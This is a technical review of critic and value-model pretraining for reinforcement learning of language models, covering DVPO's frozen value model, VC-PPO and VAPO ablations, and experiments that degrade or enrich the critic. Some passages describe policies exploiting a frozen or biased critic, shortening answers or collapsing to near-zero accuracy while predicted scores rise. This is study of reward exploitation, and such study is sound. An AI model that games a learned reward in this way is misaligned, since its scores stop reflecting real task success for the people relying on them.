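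Their preferred explanation is that a reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, and so easier to learn from limited data. To check this, they asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the advantage shrank to about one point. They add that a reward and the best policy's action values contain the same information, but getting from the first to the second means solving a hard reinforcement-learning problem. These experiments involve no value model, so they do not test DVPO, but they do show that online training can help even without new labels.

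### Does the value depend on who is writing?

The second argument is that in open-ended tasks the reward hardly depends on which policy wrote the answer. This is true by construction for a finished answer, but for an unfinished one it depends on how much the ending can still change the score. If all the endings that reasonable policies might write score within 0.1 of each other, the values under any two such policies differ by at most 0.1. That may well hold late in a reply to a request for advice, when the tone, structure and most of the content are already there. In a mathematics problem, the last line can change the score from 1 to 0, so the bound is useless.

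The argument is weak at the beginning of an answer, even for open-ended tasks. The value of an empty answer is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Training is meant to raise this average, but it could do little if the average hardly depended on the policy.

A weaker claim avoids this problem. As the policy improves, the values of competing tokens might rise by similar amounts, so that their order stays the same. For example, if the probability of success rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after one opening and from 0.5 to 0.8 after another, a frozen model is wrong about both but still ranks the second higher. DVPO only needs the order to stay the same, but the preference data doesn't guarantee that it will.

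Values can change a lot as the policy trains. In *S3AC*, which trains on reasoning tasks, only 5.0 per cent of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8 per cent for the policy at step 1,600. The problems that lead to such long answers may also have changed between the two policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the change in any one value. Still, a critic trained only on the initial policy would predict that nearly every very long answer fails, and it would keep predicting that if frozen.

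### The equivalence lemma

Huang and colleagues support the first argument with a formal result. Take the current policy π and its true action values Q^π. Let Q_R be the action values that one can derive from the reward model by working backwards from its scores, and Q_F the frozen model's predictions. The appendix assumes that both are close to the truth:

|Q_R − Q^π| ≤ ε₁ and |Q_F − Q^π| ≤ ε₂

It follows that Q_R and Q_F differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂. The two policy gradients then differ by a bounded amount, which goes to zero as the errors do. (The proof subtracts the same baseline from both, whereas DVPO subtracts none, but this makes no difference on average.)

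The result is correct, but it is little more than the triangle inequality, which implies that two numbers each within 0.05 of a third are within 0.1 of each other. The only substantive part is the assumption about Q_F. In the proof, π is the policy in training, and Q_R is derived by solving for that policy's values, so it is recomputed whenever the policy changes. Q_F is frozen, but the lemma assumes that it also remains accurate, which is the point in dispute.

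The first version states the accuracy assumptions only for the distribution of the offline data, and its proof requires the policy to stay within the data's support, writing only the kind of text the data contain. The lemma gives no bound outside that region, where the model's errors do more harm because policy training favors text with high predictions. Suppose 100 unfamiliar continuations all have a true value of 0.3, and the model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.55 on average, and the policy will learn to write that continuation. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move toward such text, but it limits good and bad departures alike.

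Staying within the data is not enough either, because a value can go stale for text that the data cover perfectly well.

### A stale value, worked through

Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Under the old policy, opening A leads to success 20 per cent of the time and opening B 50 per cent. After A, the policy chooses between a careful method that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a quick one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. It chooses the careful method one time in eight, so its success rate after A is 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.2. The policy could raise that rate to 90 per cent by learning to choose the careful method every time, while the success rate after B stays at 50 per cent.

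Let the frozen model be perfect for the old policy, and let every one of these choices be common in the data. It predicts 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.9 for the careful method and 0.1 for the quick one. Write p for the share of answers that open with A and q for the current rate of success after A. The average update to the log-odds of A against B is

DVPO: p(1 − p)(0.2 − 0.5)

Frozen baseline with observed returns: p(1 − p)(q − 0.5)

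In the second case the frozen prediction is only a baseline, so it cancels. At the start q is 0.2, and the two updates are identical and push the policy away from A. Both also train the policy to use the careful method when an answer opens with A, because the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 remain correct. As the careful method becomes more common, q rises. Once q passes 0.5, the second update changes sign and pushes the policy toward A, while the first still pushes it away.

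The table follows the average updates with a step size of 0.1, no KL penalty, and A and B equally likely at the start.

| Updates | Observed returns: share of A | Success after A | Overall success | DVPO: share of A | Success after A | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 570 | 15% | 50% | 50% | 8% | 42% | 49% |
| 1,140 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 3.5% | 53% | 50% |
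| Limit | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0% | – | 50% |

With DVPO, the policy gets better at A while choosing it less and less often. After 1,140 updates A is already the better opening, but the updates still favour B. DVPO would still look better here on most of the measures that papers call stability, because its updates are less noisy and the share of A falls steadily instead of dropping to 15 per cent and climbing back. Huang and colleagues are right that a fixed value model removes the "moving target" of actor–critic training, but training can still converge smoothly to a worse policy.

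Observed returns correct the error only if the policy improves at A before it stops trying A. If the old policy took the careful method 1 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent, the share of A would fall to about 10⁻²¹ before the two openings became equally good, so in practice the policy would stop trying A before then.

### What is left of the improvement guarantee

Huang and colleagues draw a corollary from the lemma, that PPO's guarantee of improvement carries over to DVPO. The guarantee rests on an exact identity for the expected return J of a new policy π′ compared with the current policy π:

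J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ A^π(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average is over answers that π′ writes. If π′ favours tokens with positive advantages, and stays close enough to π to write much the same texts, the return has to rise. PPO's clipping only approximates the closeness that the theory asks for, so even ordinary PPO has this guarantee in a loose sense.

The advantages in the identity are those of the policy before the update. For example, a policy might open with A half the time and now succeed in 80 per cent of those cases, while the frozen model still estimates success at 20 per cent after A and 50 per cent after B. If an update moves five percentage points of probability from A to B, the model predicts a gain of 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.015. The true change is 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.015. The corollary therefore holds only while the model's errors are smaller than the differences in value between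 actions, which is an assumption of the lemma.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose the frozen values are exact for the old policy, and at every point the new policy chooses tokens whose frozen values are on average at least as high as those of the old policy's choices. Then the new policy is at least as good as the old one, however far it has moved. This is the policy improvement theorem, and in the example it accounts for the rise from 35 to 50 per cent. Policy iteration, the classical method, would then compute the values of the new policy, under which A is worth 0.9, and improve the policy again. DVPO in effect stops after one round, which may be enough if the supervised model is already good and only a modest improvement is needed.

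A frozen model could do better if it contained the values of the best policy rather than the old one. With a KL penalty, each value is the return of the best continuation minus the penalty for departing from the supervised model. At β = 0.05, the coefficient in DVPO's main experiments, this comes to about 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, so a model frozen at these values would favour A from the first update. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn this function and prove that it yields the optimal policy for the penalised objective. But they learn it from data that they aggregate online, whereas DVPO's temporal-difference loss fits the values of whichever policies wrote the preference data.

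### Forecasts and final scores

The clearest failure of a frozen critic comes from *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026), which trains a language model that refines a whole answer in small continuous steps instead of writing it token by token. As in DVPO, the critic supplies the entire learning signal. Han, Hu and Liu pretrained the critic on the initial policy's answers to a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, and its predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.93.

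The policy started at 44.0 per cent accuracy. When Han and colleagues kept refitting the critic's output head to new answers, accuracy reached 58.2 per cent and ended at 57.5 per cent. When they froze the same critic, accuracy peaked at 49.3 per cent and ended at 0.5 per cent, while the critic's predictions approached certainty. Both runs began with the same critic, so poor pretraining cannot explain the difference. The failure is probably more drastic than DVPO's would be, because this policy follows the critic's gradient directly, which finds the critic's errors much faster than sampling tokens does.

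A frozen critic can also work. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter model and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze the critic, and used it as both the reward and the baseline. After 300 steps, the policy's average score on four benchmarks had risen from 40.0 to 41.1 per cent, compared with 41.8 for PPO with real verification from the same starting point. The policy had already been through 700 steps of PPO and had little left to gain, so the critic only had to remain accurate for small changes in the policy.

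An important difference from DVPO, where stale values are concerned, is that every token's advantage in this method includes the reward, which is the critic's prediction at the last available token, usually after the answer is complete. The correct score for a finished answer does not change with the policy. In the example with two openings, such a score would reflect that answers after A had begun to succeed, and the update would change sign. In DVPO, the model's prediction at the last token affects only that token's update. The update for every earlier token uses a forecast of how the old policies would have finished the answer.

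Even the critic's final scores were unreliable as rewards without correction. In an early run, Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward. The critic scored short answers higher, so the policy's answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. Training became stable when they corrected the score for length and then converted it to pass or fail, so that raising a passing score further did not increase the reward. The cut-off still became too lenient over time. The share of answers that passed exceeded the share that were correct by at most one point at the start and by about five points at step 300, although the critic still ranked answers about as well as before.

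### Refreshing the frozen model

Huang and colleagues acknowledge several limits of DVPO. It assumes that the preference data cover the relevant texts and that the value model's errors on those texts are bounded. Its guidance "may fail in highly non-stationary settings" because the value model does not adapt as the policy changes. A frozen model also cannot make full use of new human feedback that arrives during training. As future work, they propose refreshing the value model occasionally with new preference data, but not so often that training becomes unstable.

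New preference data would help with answers unlike any in the old data. Correcting a stale value only requires sampling new answers from the current policy and scoring them with the existing reward model. In the example, a refresh after 1,140 updates would put A at 0.53 and B at 0.50, which would reverse the direction of training. But only 3.5 per cent of answers open with A by then, and telling 0.53 from 0.50 with reasonable confidence takes about a thousand such answers, or some 30,000 answers in all. Much later, the new data would contain hardly any answers that open with A. Refreshing earlier and more often avoids this problem, and refreshing for every batch gives the method an online critic again.

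A refresh does not have to retrain the whole value model. Han and colleagues kept the body of their critic frozen and refitted only the output head between policy updates. When they trained the body as well, accuracy peaked at 49.7 per cent, below the 58.2 per cent they reached with the head alone.

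## Ablation studies on long mathematical reasoning

An ablation study removes one part of a method and measures how much worse the result becomes. Much of the experimental evidence for value pretraining comes from two such studies by the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Yuan and colleagues introduced VC-PPO in March 2025, and a month later *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built a larger method on it. In both methods, the critic keeps learning while the policy trains.

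Both studies train Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and public weights. They test it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The VC-PPO study first fine-tunes the model on a few dozen examples of long reasoning followed by an answer. It then trains the model on past AIME questions and other hard problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. VAPO starts from the pretrained model without the fine-tuning examples. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are the average percentage of correct answers.

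### Answers that shrink

Yuan and colleagues began with plain PPO, using λ = 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model. The policy's answers collapsed in length, and the run scored 5.6 with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens. In the *VAPO* experiments, plain PPO scored 5, and the policy ended up answering without any reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues reach their explanation by elimination. The rule that checks answers does not assess the reasoning, so it does not favor short answers, and without a KL penalty only the advantages can move the policy. They plotted advantages against token position and found that earlier tokens had higher advantages. They attribute this to the reward model's low scores for unfinished text, which make the critic's predictions rise along the answer even when the text has not improved the chance of success.

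Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 per token. Every temporal-difference error before the end of the answer is then +0.01, and at λ = 0.95 the advantage of an early token is

0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

With an accurate critic, the average would be zero.

This sum reaches 95 per cent of its limit within about 60 tokens. If the predictions rise steadily, a token 5,000 places from the end therefore gets the same +0.2 as one 100 places from the end, and only the last few dozen tokens get less. The first tokens of a long answer can have the largest advantages only if the predictions rise fastest near the start. The rate of 0.01 is also too high for answers of this length. Yue and colleagues mention −4 to 4 as a possible range for a reward model's scores. If the predictions rise across that whole range over 8,000 tokens, the rate is 0.001 per token and the excess is 0.02.

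### Whether the diagnosis explains the shortening

The bonus for early tokens can shorten answers only if the critic's error favours stopping over continuing. Suppose the policy can stop now or reason for another 100 tokens, and would be right half the time either way, so the true value is 0 on the scale from −1 to 1. The critic predicts −1 now, and its prediction rises by 0.01 per token to reach 0 at the end. Continuing gets an advantage of about +0.2. Stopping gets the reward minus the current prediction, which averages 0 − (−1) = +1, so the update favours stopping even though stopping doesn't improve accuracy.

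This can happen even if the critic's values do not rise steadily. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an early summarisation experiment, a critic copied from the reward model gives negative values at most tokens and a positive value only at the token that ends the answer. A critic that is too low by the same amount at every token also favours stopping, although early tokens then get little or no bonus.

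Measurements of ordinary reward models also suggest that scores do not climb steadily through an answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models from seven base models and measured their scores partway through answers. When only the first halves of two answers were scored, five of the seven models ranked the one people had preferred higher between 48 and 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The two largest reached 60 per cent. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores of neighbouring tokens typically differed by about 1.0, a hundred times the rise in the example above. A slow climb could still show up in an average over many answers, but noise would hide it in any single one.

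Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, have a different account of length under PPO. For λ below 1 and a critic whose predictions change slowly, they show that the average loss over an answer of T tokens is roughly proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ))

where R is the reward minus the critic's prediction just before the end. Training lowers the loss, so a negative R favours long answers and a positive R favours short ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, and the loss fell as the answers grew.

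Most early answers to hard competition problems are wrong, so this account seems to predict longer answers, the opposite of the collapse. But that prediction requires R to have the same sign as the reward, which may not hold if the critic is badly scaled. If the critic predicts −3 just before the end, even a wrong answer with a reward of −1 has an R of +2. Every answer then has a positive R, and short answers gain the most. Neither ByteDance paper describes the reward model it used, so it is unclear whether its scores were that low.

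All three mechanisms that could shorten answers start with predictions that are too low, and training the critic on observed returns would correct those predictions in each case. This training can therefore help even if the steady climb is only part of the explanation.

The mismatch is probably worse in these experiments than in RLHF. When the reward comes from a reward model, a critic copied from that model is right about finished answers. Here a rule supplies the reward, so the copied critic can be wrong about finished answers too. The answers are also far longer. At λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches the first token of a 50-token summary with a weight of 0.08, which gives some protection against a bad critic. Over several thousand tokens, that weight falls to almost zero and the protection is lost.

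This may explain why earlier researchers recommended the practice that Yuan and colleagues blame. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, starting the critic from the reward model "can greatly improve initial gradients to the policy". It cites Noukhovitch and colleagues, whom Huang and colleagues also credit with finding that a pretrained value model makes convergence more stable. If both citations refer to the same result, the original evidence for the stability claim concerns a critic that starts from a reward model, the starting point that value pretraining is meant to replace.

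### The pretraining procedure

Yuan and colleagues correct the critic before the policy moves:

1. Hold the policy fixed, for instance at the supervised model, and keep sampling answers from it.
2. Score each answer with the rule, and train the critic at every token to predict the return that the answer actually received (λ = 1).
3. Watch the value loss, which is the critic's average squared error, and the explained variance, and continue until both have settled.
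4. Save the critic, and load it at the start of every later experiment.
5. Run PPO, updating the policy and the critic together.

Both papers recommend training until value loss and explained variance reach "low" values. This must be a mistake for explained variance, since a low value means the critic predicts badly.

Step 2 is ordinary regression, because the policy and the targets stay fixed while the critic learns. Step 4 avoids repeating the pretraining for each experiment, but the experiments then share one critic, so repeating the policy training doesn't show how much the result depends on random variation in the pretraining.

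An online critic would correct many of the same errors with enough training. In PPO runs on preference data, Nikulkov found that a critic initialised from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. In the runs that collapsed, the answers were already getting shorter early in training, so the correction may come too late.

After value pretraining, Yuan and colleagues no longer saw the answers collapse. This is good evidence that the critic was at fault, because the policy, the problems and the rule were unchanged. It is weaker evidence about which of the critic's faults mattered, since pretraining corrects both the scale of the predictions and their trend along the answer.

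### Separate and adaptive values of lambda

Decoupled GAE, the second component of VC-PPO, uses λ = 1 for the critic's training targets and a lower λ, 0.95 by default, for the policy's advantages.

Yue and colleagues go further and let the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α set to 0.05, λ is the familiar 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens, 0.99 for 2,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. At 8,000 tokens, the weight of the final reward halves about every 280 tokens, compared with every 13.5 when λ is 0.95. Answers shorter than 400 tokens get a smaller λ, which falls to zero at 20 tokens.

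This adds little to the observed reward's influence on early tokens. At the first token, the final reward has a weight of λˡ, which is close to e^(−1/α) regardless of the answer's length. With α at 0.05, that is e^(−20), or about two billionths. The reward acts directly on roughly the last twentieth of the answer, and earlier tokens depend on the critic's predictions.

Two later recipes, *S3AC* and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), keep the formula but use a very different α of 1.5, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.51 at the first token. A poor critic can bias the policy much less at that setting, so removing value pretraining may do more damage in VAPO than it would in these later recipes.

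### What changes between the VC-PPO runs

With the 8,000-token limit, the full VC-PPO scored 41.9 on AIME, compared with 5.6 for plain PPO. A run labelled as lacking decoupled GAE scored 29.4. Yuan and colleagues write that removing either component alone hurt performance, but they report no run that lacks only value pretraining.

The labels also omit some of the settings. In a separate experiment that varied the policy's λ, the run at λ = 1 has the same AIME score as the run "without decoupled GAE" (29.4), the same score for getting at least one of 32 attempts right (66.7), and the same score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (46.9). Only the results on programming problems differ, at 8.4 and 9.9. These are almost certainly the same run, with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. Similarly, the full method's scores are much closer to those of the run at λ = 0.99 than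 to those of the run at 0.95, the value given in the description of the experiments. On this reading, the settings were as follows.

| Run | Value pretraining | λ for critic | λ for policy | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| "Without decoupled GAE" | Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| Full method | Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| Lower policy λ | Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Lowest policy λ | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
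| Missing run | No | 1 | 0.95 or 0.99 | – |

The rise from 5.6 to 29.4 reflects both value pretraining and a change of λ from 0.95 to 1 for the policy's advantages and the critic's targets. A fairer comparison is between plain PPO and the run with the policy's λ at 0.95, which scored 41.3. The policy's advantages use the same λ in both, so the gain of about 36 points must come from how the critic was trained. The missing run would show whether the gain came from pretraining, the critic's better targets during PPO, or both.

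Work by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggests that λ could account for much of the difference. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, they ran PPO on the same base model with λ = 1 for both networks and no value pretraining, and scored 48.1 on the 2024 AIME questions. In a smaller comparison, λ = 0.95 made the reward rise slowly and fluctuate, and answer length became unstable. Their critic started with a random output layer instead of a reward model, they trained on about 129,000 problems, and they made 12 critic updates for each policy update. Because of these differences, their score cannot replace the missing result in the table, but it shows that PPO can train this model to do long reasoning without a pretrained critic.

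The improvement reported in the VC-PPO paper's introduction, from 5.6 to 49.0, also compares runs with different length limits. The first score comes from runs limited to 8,000 tokens and the second from a run limited to 16,000, for which the results section gives 48.8. At the 8,000-token limit, the score rises from 5.6 to 41.9. The remaining gain of about seven points comes from allowing longer answers, which is unrelated to the critic.

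### Removing only value pretraining

The ablations in *VAPO* include the comparison that VC-PPO lacks. Yue and colleagues made seven changes to plain PPO, then removed them one at a time and scored each run on the 30 questions from AIME 2024.

| Removed from the full recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| A higher upper limit for clipping | 46 |
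| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers per prompt | 55 |
| All seven (plain PPO) | 5 |

Value pretraining matters by far the most. Without it, the answers collapsed as they had under plain PPO, and the score never rose above about 11, even though the critic's targets still used λ = 1. At least in this recipe, better targets during PPO did not make up for initializing the critic from a reward model. This makes it more likely that pretraining also produced much of the gain in VC-PPO.

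Sampling noise cannot explain a gap of 49 points. Each score averages 960 answers, 32 for each of the 30 questions, so its standard error from sampling is at most 1.6 points. Three runs of the full recipe reached peak scores of 60 to 61.

However, neither the ablated runs nor any of the runs in VC-PPO have reported repeats. The close agreement between three healthy runs is little evidence of how often an unhealthy one fails. If a run without value pretraining collapsed only half the time, a single run could have ended near 11 or much higher. Plain PPO collapsed in both studies, and so did VAPO without value pretraining, so there are some informal repeats. But if each run had an even chance of collapsing, all three would still collapse one time in eight. Yuan and colleagues call the failure of plain PPO inevitable, which suggests that they saw it more often than they report.

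The seven drops in the table add up to 123 points, but the full recipe and plain PPO differ by only 55, so the 49 points also can't be treated as the amount that value pretraining contributes. The components depend on one another, and a policy whose answers have collapsed cannot benefit from the other six changes. Adding only value pretraining to plain PPO would show its effect without them, but neither study reports such a run.

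The main limit on this result is the critic used for comparison. Without value pretraining, VAPO's critic starts from a reward model. Neither study tests the starting point used in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, a copy of the language model with a new output layer. Such a critic can begin with predictions near zero throughout the answer, so it need not start out too low. The ablation shows that value pretraining prepares a critic for long reasoning with verifiable rewards much better than starting from an unadjusted reward model, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit a simpler starting point would give.

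Yue and colleagues saw no crashes in their VAPO runs, but VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps when Hou and colleagues used it as a baseline for training a model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Their system updates the policy while answers are still being written, so the policy learns partly from answers by older versions of itself. Hou and colleagues blame the clipping rule, which excluded almost no tokens even when the versions had diverged, a problem that a sound critic does not prevent.

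### How much pretraining is enough

Yuan and colleagues saved the critic after 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining and started a policy training run from each checkpoint. They reported results after 100 steps of policy training.

| Measure | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, at least one of 32 attempts correct | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
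| Programming | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

The paper concludes that 100 steps of pretraining is best and suggests that the critic overfits after that. All four results improve from 50 to 100 steps, which makes that gain fairly convincing. From 100 to 150 steps, only the AIME score declines, while the other three results are level or slightly better. Each column also seems to be a single run, so the evidence that too much pretraining does harm is weak.

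The critic can still overfit by memorising which problems the initial policy tends to solve, although it cannot memorise particular answers because the procedure keeps sampling new ones. Those success rates are correct when policy training begins but become outdated as the policy improves. A critic that fits them too closely might take longer to adjust.

Later experiments have used far more pretraining data without obvious harm. *S3AC* compares two pretrained critics, one trained on 65,536 answers from the initial policy alone and the other on 327,680 answers from more varied data, with almost ten times as many tokens. After 1,600 policy updates, the policies trained with these critics averaged 79.86 and 80.78, respectively, on seven benchmarks. The difference of less than a point comes from one run of each kind and could reflect either the amount of data or its variety. Still, the results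 count against the idea that long pretraining generally harms a critic. Hou and colleagues go further and call a large pretraining set essential, but none of their ablations varies its size.

Step counts from different papers are a poor guide to how much to pretrain a critic. VAPO pretrains its critic for 50 steps, half the number that worked best in VC-PPO, while Pan and colleagues used 200 for their puzzle-solving agents. A step can also mean different things within one paper. VAPO samples 8,192 answers at a time and splits them into batches of 512 for updates. Its critic was therefore trained on about 410,000 answers if a pretraining step is a round of sampling, or about 26,000 if it is a single update.

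### Two phases in the loss curve

During pretraining in VC-PPO, the value loss fell steeply and then much more slowly. Yuan and colleagues call the first phase range alignment, in which the critic's predictions move to the right scale. They call the second phase knowledge injection and believe the critic then learns which tokens are more advantageous. They think this phase is why value pretraining works better than a brief warm-up, and they cite the gain from extending pretraining from 50 to 100 steps.

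The account of the first phase is easy to believe because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. The experiments in *S3AC* also support it, although their critic starts with a new output layer. Making that layer's initial weights smaller reduced the average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45. Over the last 20 updates, the loss was 0.24 with the larger weights and 0.21 with the smaller ones, so most of the early difference came from the scale of the starting predictions and soon disappeared.

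The slow phase is harder to interpret, because a critic can reduce its loss a lot without learning anything about individual tokens. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, with rewards of 1 and −1. A critic that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 1. A critic that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, predicting 0.8 for every token of an answer to an easy problem and −0.8 for every token of an answer to a hard one, has an error of 0.36, which is 64 per cent lower.

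Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt would estimate the problem's difficulty without a critic. The loss curve and the final AIME scores don't separate the critic's knowledge of this difficulty from what it has learned about tokens. Showing that pretraining teaches the critic about tokens would require comparing its predictions at different points in answers to the same problem with how often the policy succeeds from those points.

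*S3AC* gives two examples of a pretrained critic responding to progress within an answer. In one answer, to a multiple-choice question, the critic's prediction rose sharply from negative values towards zero when the policy computed 0.1622 and matched it to the option 0.1614. In the other, the prediction rose when the policy found the possible values of a sequence, and again when it identified which of them the question asked for. Because the researchers selected both examples, the examples do not show how often a pretrained critic responds this way.

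## Experiments that change the critic's quality directly

The ablations on long reasoning compare whole training recipes, so a difference in score could come from anything that value pretraining changes. A more direct test alters the critic's predictions and leaves the rest of training unchanged. Pan and colleagues ran such tests while developing EVPO, their method for switching between a critic and an average. They set λ to 1, so errors in the critic could add noise to the policy updates but not bias them.

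The tests use a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and two grid games. In Sokoban, the model has up to ten moves to push a box onto a target in a six-by-six grid. In FrozenLake, it crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only one time in three. Both games give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a small penalty for malformed output.

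### Adding noise to a good critic

In an ordinary PPO run on Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 of 500 steps. During those steps, gradient norms were high, and the success rate was low and unstable. Pan and colleagues measured explained variance over all 128 games in a batch, so the critic could have scored above zero just by telling hard boards from easy ones.

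The timing alone does not show that the critic caused the instability, because a policy that has only begun to learn a game may have large gradients whatever the baseline. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a policy and critic on FrozenLake for 200 steps, until performance levelled off. From that checkpoint, they continued training for 150 steps with random noise added to every critic prediction, repeating this at four noise levels. Success on validation games fell further with each increase in noise, and the policy collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10.

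For comparison, the critic's predictions had an average magnitude of about 0.5. A reward that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so each noise level limits how high explained variance can be, even for a critic that was perfect before the noise was added.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest possible explained variance |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 |
| 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −35 |
| 10 | −399 |

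The experiment is good evidence that a noisy critic can ruin a policy that already works. Random updates average out to zero only over many batches, and before then they can move the policy far from where it was. But the policy collapsed completely only at a noise level far beyond anything in the training runs discussed so far. The critic without pretraining in *T1*, which started at −33.6, was about as bad as a critic with noise of 3. The experiment also can't show at what point a critic becomes harmful, because explained variance could be positive only at the lowest noise level.

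### Giving the critic more information

*Le Critique* reports the opposite manipulation, in which a "privileged" critic receives information that the policy doesn't have, such as the solution to the Sudoku the policy is working on. At λ = 1, this doesn't change the average policy update, provided the extra information doesn't depend on the tokens the policy generates afterward. Any gain must therefore come from less noisy updates.

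The experiments train a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, on a mixture of computer-generated puzzles with one or eight answers per prompt, and on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. In all four settings, the privileged critic had a higher explained variance than an ordinary one, and its policy earned more reward, averaged over two or three seeds. Both gaps were largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve part of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be completed.

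When the model wrote one answer per puzzle, the two policies improved at similar rates for much of the run, but the one with the ordinary critic levelled off earlier. So a critic's accuracy can matter well after the first few dozen steps. However, pretraining doesn't give a critic this lasting advantage in information, because a pretrained critic receives only the text that the policy receives.

A more accurate critic does not always raise the reward. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, *T1* increased the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's, and the critic's explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. *T1* attributes this to most hard tasks earning the same reward of zero, so predicting returns more accurately could not reveal partial progress that the reward ignored.

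### Training the critic first, or ignoring it for a while

Pan and colleagues then tested two remedies for the critic's poor start, on both grid games:

- Warm-up: they trained the critic alone for 200 steps, on games played by the unchanged policy, and then started ordinary PPO.
- Suppression: they started training the policy and the critic together, but used the batch's average return as the baseline for the first 50 steps on Sokoban or 25 on FrozenLake. The critic kept learning in the background, and its predictions replaced the average afterwards.

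(They call the second remedy "cold-start", which elsewhere usually means a critic without pretraining.)

Warm-up and suppression both gave faster and steadier learning curves than plain PPO. This is some evidence against the view that pretraining works because of what it teaches the critic, since suppression only shields the policy from the critic's worst predictions and doesn't train the critic before policy updates begin. Suppression also needs no extra data or compute, whereas 200 steps of warm-up on Sokoban use 25,600 games before the first policy update. On FrozenLake, the warm-up is as long as the entire policy training run.

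The average return was not a good baseline on Sokoban. GRPO, which uses it throughout training, reached a success rate of only 0.156, compared with 0.139 for the untrained model. So the policy probably learned little during the 50 steps of suppression, and suppression probably helped mainly by preventing harm.

Pan and colleagues compare each remedy with plain PPO using only one seed, and they show learning curves without final scores. They do not compare the remedies with each other or combine them. They chose the length of the suppression to cover the period of negative explained variance, so it is puzzling that on Sokoban the suppression ends after 50 steps, even though the plain run's critic was still poor at step 150. Perhaps the critic improves faster when the policy is steadier, or perhaps a critic with an explained variance just below zero does little damage.

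*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a model to decide when to use a search tool. Its policy and critic share most of their parameters. Without a warm-up, the critic's early gradients corrupt the shared network, which policy training then has to undo. Omitting the warm-up lowered performance by about nine points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Suppressing the critic's predictions by replacing them with an average would not prevent this damage, because the critic's gradients would still reach the shared network.

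### Telling avoidance from knowledge

Yuan and colleagues attribute the benefit of value pretraining to "knowledge injection", meaning what the critic learns about individual tokens. The grid-game results don't refute this, because they come from short answers with λ set to 1. VC-PPO trains on answers of several thousand tokens and uses a lower λ for the policy, which lets the critic's errors introduce bias. Each explanation could account for part of the gain.

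An experiment to separate them would need at least three kinds of run, with the same policy, problems and number of critic updates before the critic's predictions first count:

| Run | Critic's preparation | Baseline in the first steps |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Learns in the background | Average of several answers to the same problem |
| Difficulty only | Pretrained to predict, at every token, the average return for the problem | Critic |
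| Full pretraining | Pretrained to predict, at every token, the return of that particular answer | Critic |

The "difficulty only" critic would learn the right scale and which problems are hard, but nothing about progress within an answer. If pretraining helps only by avoiding a bad start, all three runs should do about equally well. If knowledge of individual tokens matters, full pretraining should do best, and its lead over the "difficulty only" run would measure how much that knowledge helps. A fourth run, with full pretraining followed by suppression, would show whether the knowledge still helps after the policy has changed.

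Each run would need several seeds. λ should be 1 while the average serves as a constant baseline, because at 0.95 all but the last few dozen tokens would receive almost no learning signal.

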